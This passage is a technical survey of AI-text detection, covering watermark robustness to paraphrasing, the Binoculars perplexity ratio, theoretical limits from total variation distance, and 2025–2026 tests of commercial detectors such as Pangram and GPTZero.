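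The theorem guarantees the quality of the new text, but not that it keeps the original meaning. A student needs only an essay that would get the same grade, so the result applies fully to cheating. It is less of a threat when someone has to keep the exact content, as with a leaked report. A patient attacker can reduce ε in the length formula to zero, and then a longer text no longer helps the detector. Zhang and colleagues still see uses for weak watermarks, such as keeping AI text out of training data and making cheating less convenient.

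### Studies from 2026

Recent work suggests that the ordinary z-score misses some of the evidence that survives paraphrasing. Mansouri, Marvania and Safikhani (2026), in *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text*, paraphrased text with a green-list watermark up to eight times. The surviving green tokens were unevenly spread, so a single score for the whole text diluted them. Their detector examines the text window by window and also measures how stable the pattern is under further paraphrasing. On 1,500-token texts paraphrased eight times, it reached an AUROC of 0.912, while three neural-network detectors scored between 0.41 and 0.44, worse than guessing.

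This supports Goldstein's view that long texts retain a trace of the watermark even after many ordinary paraphrases. But under the same normal-curve assumption as before, a detector with an AUROC of 0.912 would catch only about a third of the texts at a false positive rate of 1%. Because a trained classifier makes the final decision, the method also loses one of the original watermark's main attractions, a false positive rate that follows from a simple calculation.

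Other researchers try to put the signal where rewording is less likely to disturb it. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes watermarks that work on the meaning of whole sentences instead of single tokens. These tolerate rewording better but need more computation, because the model may have to write several candidate sentences for each one it keeps. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), a signal made by steering the model's internal activations survived paraphrasing better than the Maryland watermark. Its detector became slightly less accurate when the researchers also paraphrased the human texts, because paraphrasing made some of them look like the model's own.

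Newer watermarks do not always withstand rewriting better than older ones. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) introduces a watermark for models that process each token with only a few of their many specialized subnetworks. After a single paraphrase that largely kept the meaning, its detector caught 34.9% of the watermarked texts from one model and 57.0% from another, while flagging at most 1.1% of paraphrased texts without the watermark.

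## Binoculars and the theoretical limit on detecting unmarked text

A watermark doesn't help if the model never used one, or if someone has rewritten the text heavily enough to remove it. In those cases, the only evidence is the wording itself. Goldstein's group built Binoculars to detect AI-generated text from its wording, while Feizi's group argued that this evidence would disappear as models improved.

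### The capybara problem

The perplexity of a text depends on the prompt as well as the author, and a detector usually doesn't have the prompt. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer is unsurprising given the request, but without it, a paragraph about a capybara studying black holes is very improbable, and a detector that relies on perplexity alone will classify it as human writing.

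Binoculars corrects for this by estimating how surprising the text ought to be. It uses two closely related open models, Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct, a version trained further to follow instructions. At position i in a text of L tokens, let pᵢ(k) be the probability that Falcon-7B gives to token k, let qᵢ(k) be the probability from Falcon-7B-Instruct, and let xᵢ be the token that actually appears. Then:

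log-perplexity = −(1/L) Σᵢ ln qᵢ(xᵢ)

log-cross-perplexity = −(1/L) Σᵢ Σₖ pᵢ(k) ln qᵢ(k)

Binoculars score = log-perplexity / log-cross-perplexity

The first quantity is the average surprise of the actual tokens. The second is the average surprise expected if Falcon-7B had drawn each token at random from its own probabilities. An unusual subject raises both, so its effect largely cancels out in the ratio. A lower score suggests that a machine wrote the text.

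For example, suppose both models give three possible tokens probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The expected surprise is 0.83. The most likely token has a surprise of 0.40, so a text made up only of that token scores 0.48, while one made up only of the second most likely token scores 1.7. Tokens drawn at random from these probabilities would score 1 on average, about the same as human writing. Chatbots score lower, presumably because they pick likely tokens more often than a random draw from a small model would.

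The capybara text had a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text. Its Binoculars score was 0.73, which implies a log-cross-perplexity of about 3.0. The score was below the 0.901 threshold, so Binoculars correctly classified the text as machine-written. DetectGPT classified it as human, and GPTZero's result was inconclusive at 49.71%.

### Results on the models of 2023

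The group tested Binoculars on text from ChatGPT, which at the time meant GPT-3.5, without training it on any ChatGPT output. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, it caught over 90% of the texts in all three collections:

| Text type | Perplexity alone | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| News | 65% | 95% |
| Creative writing | 86% | 93% |
| Student essays | 78% | 98% |

Changes in style made little difference. When the researchers told a Llama model to write like a pirate, Binoculars missed only about 1% more of its texts. In languages that are rare in Falcon's training data, Binoculars seldom flagged human writing but missed much of the machine text.

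The results for GPT-4 were inconsistent. Binoculars caught 89.57% of the GPT-4 answers in a public collection from 2023. But when the group gave GPT-4 prompts from the same collection in March 2024, Binoculars caught only 54 of its 129 new answers, compared with 125 of 129 from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. The second GPT-4 result appears only in an appendix. All these tests cover ordinary use, not deliberate attempts to evade detection.

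### Non-native writers and famous texts

Detectors that rely on perplexity can also mistake human writing for AI text. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes an experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 TOEFL essays. Eighteen essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 were flagged by at least one. People writing in a second language often use a narrower vocabulary and familiar constructions, which lowers perplexity. When Liang's group had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the false positive rate fell to 11.6%.

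Hans and colleagues tested Binoculars for this bias on essays from EssayForum, a website where learners of English post their writing. It classified 99.67% of them correctly, both before and after grammar correction. This is a great improvement, though Liang had used different essays. Because humans wrote all the EssayForum essays, every error was a false accusation, at a rate of 33 per 10,000 essays. That is well above the group's own standard for accusing people, which is 0.01%, or one per 10,000. The researchers had chosen the 0.901 threshold to maximize overall accuracy, not to guarantee a low false positive rate.

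Schnell also cites a 2024 study by Yang Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors for essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test. The detectors separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and showed no bias against non-native writers. Bias is therefore avoidable, at least when developers can train and test a detector on the kind of writing it will check.

Of the 11 famous human texts that the group tried, Binoculars classified three as machine-written: the US Constitution (0.76), the "I have a dream" speech (0.81) and a passage from the *Cosmos* series (0.85). Hans and colleagues consider this consistent with the score, which measures how likely a language model is to produce the text. Flagging text that a model has memorized may be acceptable in a plagiarism check, but it would be a mistake to treat the score as a finding about who wrote the text.

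### Feizi's limit on every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues asked how well the best possible detector could do. Their answer depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text. TV is the largest difference, across all sets of texts, between the probability that a human text falls in the set and the probability that an AI text does. It is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

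The texts that a detector flags are one such set. Its true positive rate therefore cannot exceed its false positive rate by more than TV. If TV is 0.2 and the detector flags 1% of human texts, it can catch at most 21% of AI texts. Averaging this ceiling over all false positive rates from 0 to 1 gives the theorem:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI text caught at a 1% false positive rate |
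|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The proof holds for any detector and any two sources of text. More computing power or training data can bring a detector closer to the limit but cannot raise the limit.

The theorem does not establish how large TV is for real text. Feizi's pessimism depends on a separate premise, that more advanced models will imitate human text more closely. Sadasivan and colleagues call this an assumption and offer two experiments as evidence for it. In the first, they created an artificial language of three-token sequences, trained small neural networks of different sizes on it, and calculated TV exactly. Larger networks came closer to the true distribution. In the second, they compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2 with the kind of web text it was trained to imitate. They could not estimate probabilities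 for every possible sequence, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. The estimated TV again fell as the models grew.

These experiments are weak evidence about modern chatbots. Sorting tokens into five groups can hide differences between two sources but not create them, so the true distances may be larger and may follow a different trend. Both experiments also used models trained only to imitate their data. Developers train chatbots further to give helpful answers, and a more capable chatbot does not necessarily write more like a person.

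Even if the premise is true, it does not rule out watermarks, because a watermark deliberately moves a model's text away from human text. Under the hard green-list rule, the model always writes 16 green tokens in a row, while a person who doesn't know the rule almost never does. For anyone who holds the key, the total variation distance (TV) is therefore above 0.9999. Sadasivan and colleagues accept that the ceiling on detecting watermarked text can be close to 1, and rely on paraphrasing to lower it.

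### Why more text can help

Furong Huang's group replied within a month. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accepted the theorem but pointed out that it limits what a detector can learn from a single sample. Someone checking whether a bot runs a Twitter account, for example, can collect hundreds of posts.

Suppose, for example, that a coin is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time. For one toss, TV is 0.1, so a guess about which coin it is will be little better than chance. For 100 tosses, TV is about 0.69, and for 400 it is above 0.95. Anyone who calls the coin biased when 400 tosses give at least 221 heads, and fair otherwise, will be right about 98% of the time, whichever coin it is.

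Chakraborty and colleagues proved that TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as independent samples accumulate, provided the two sources are not identical. The number of samples needed for a given AUROC is of the order of

(1/TV²) · ln(1/(1 − AUROC))

Halving TV therefore quadruples the number of samples needed. The two Maryland results are compatible, as Schnell also notes, because Feizi's theorem limits how well a detector can perform on the text it receives, and Huang's group calculated how that limit rises as the detector receives more text.

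However, the tokens in a single essay are not like independent tosses, because the topic, the prompt and the preceding words influence many tokens at once. After an essay has introduced Barack Obama, further uses of his name add almost no evidence about its author. In the extreme case where every toss copies the first, 400 tosses provide no more evidence than one, and TV stays at 0.1. In Chakraborty and colleagues' second theorem, which covers dependent text, the number of sentences required rises with the number of related sentences and the strength of the link between them. Schnell makes the more cautious general point that a longer text cannot make an ideal detector worse but may not reduce its error rate to zero.

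The coin example also assumes that all human writing follows one distribution. Schnell argues that it doesn't, since a schoolchild in an exam and a scientist writing in a second language produce very different prose. The posts in one account usually come from one person. If that person writes very predictably, a detector that relies on predictability will misclassify every post, and collecting more posts will make the wrong result look more certain.

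In the experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues, detectors improved with longer text, in some cases from an AUROC of about 0.5 to 0.9. Paraphrasing lowered performance by roughly 15%, but longer text still helped. In another test, a simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.73 with one text and 0.97 with two from the same source. That increase is suspiciously large, because a second independent text should raise 0.73 only to about 0.81 if scores follow normal curves of equal width. Pairing the texts also gave the classifier many more training examples, which may account for some of the difference.

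### Tests on newer models

David (2026), in *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, tested Binoculars on several generations of commercial models. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught these shares of text from OpenAI's models:

| Model | Academic | News | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62% | 41% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 1% | 40% |
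| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 9% | 27% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 11% | 30% |

On academic text, Binoculars caught less than the 1% that random guessing would catch, because the most predictable human articles scored lower than almost everything the newer models wrote. The AUROC for GPT-4o's academic text was 0.88, so looking only at the AUROC would have missed the failure. Results for Anthropic's models were more mixed. Binoculars caught 81% of the creative writing by Claude 4 Sonnet, released in May 2025, but only 6% of its academic text.

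The thesis does not cover GPT-5, but two secondhand tables of benchmark results from Wizwand suggest that the decline continued. *AI Text Detection on Vanilla Generations 1.0 (test)* lists a detection rate of 0% for Binoculars on GPT-5. *LLM-generated text detection on MELD GPT-5.4-Mini (eval)* lists 0.2% on GPT-5.4-Mini at a 1% false positive rate.

David suggests that newer models write text whose statistics are closer to those of human writing. Another result in the thesis is evidence that this change does not yet fulfill Feizi's premise. A classifier that David trained on examples from each model caught at least 95% of each model's text, also at a false positive rate of 1%. By Feizi's inequality, TV must then be at least 0.94. The newer models' text had become hard to distinguish from human writing by the one statistic Binoculars uses, but other differences remained. For Binoculars, a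 model's similarity to Falcon probably matters more than its age. In *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026), Binoculars still caught 94.5% of news text from Granite 8B, a small open model about the size of Falcon-7B, at a false positive rate of about 1%.

Trained detectors, however, have to be updated for new models. David's classifier for GPT-3.5 caught only 22% of text from o4-mini. A detector trained on all eight models in the thesis was also unreliable at a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%, catching between 3% and 90% of a model's text depending on the model and the random seed used in training.

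Commercial developers can update their detectors continually. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial products with an open RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2 text, using 1,992 human passages and matching passages from four 2025 models. The RoBERTa classifier had AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.78. Pangram, one of the commercial products, had AUROCs of at least 0.997 and made almost no errors on medium and long passages. It also withstood StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites AI text to avoid detection, while GPTZero and Originality.ai were vulnerable to it.

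In June 2026, the research organization Epoch AI tested the same three products on text from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human passages all predated ChatGPT and came from 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Each model wrote some passages from a plain prompt of a few words, and others from a prompt that included five passages by one of these people and told it to imitate the style. All were about 500 words long.

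| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged (of 495) | 0 | 0 | 19 (4%) |
| Plain-prompt AI passages missed (of 297) | 0 | 2 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| Imitation passages missed (of 297) | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |

Pangram's result for plain prompts means that TV was close to 1 for this kind of text. In mid-2026, language models' default prose was therefore still distinguishable from that of the human writers in the sample. But those writers were experienced and published, and a low false positive rate on their work may not carry over to students or to people writing in a second language.

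Imitation is closer to what Sadasivan and colleagues had in mind, since their theorem also covers a model that mimics a particular person or group. When models had five sample passages to imitate, each detector missed at least a tenth of the texts. Scientific writing was the hardest to catch, with 24% to 29% missed, compared with 1% to 5% of fiction. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages in which Gemini imitated an author. A better detector might catch some of these, so the misses do not measure how far TV fell. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" authorship as a miss. Without that rule, Pangram would have missed 6% of all imitations instead of 10%.
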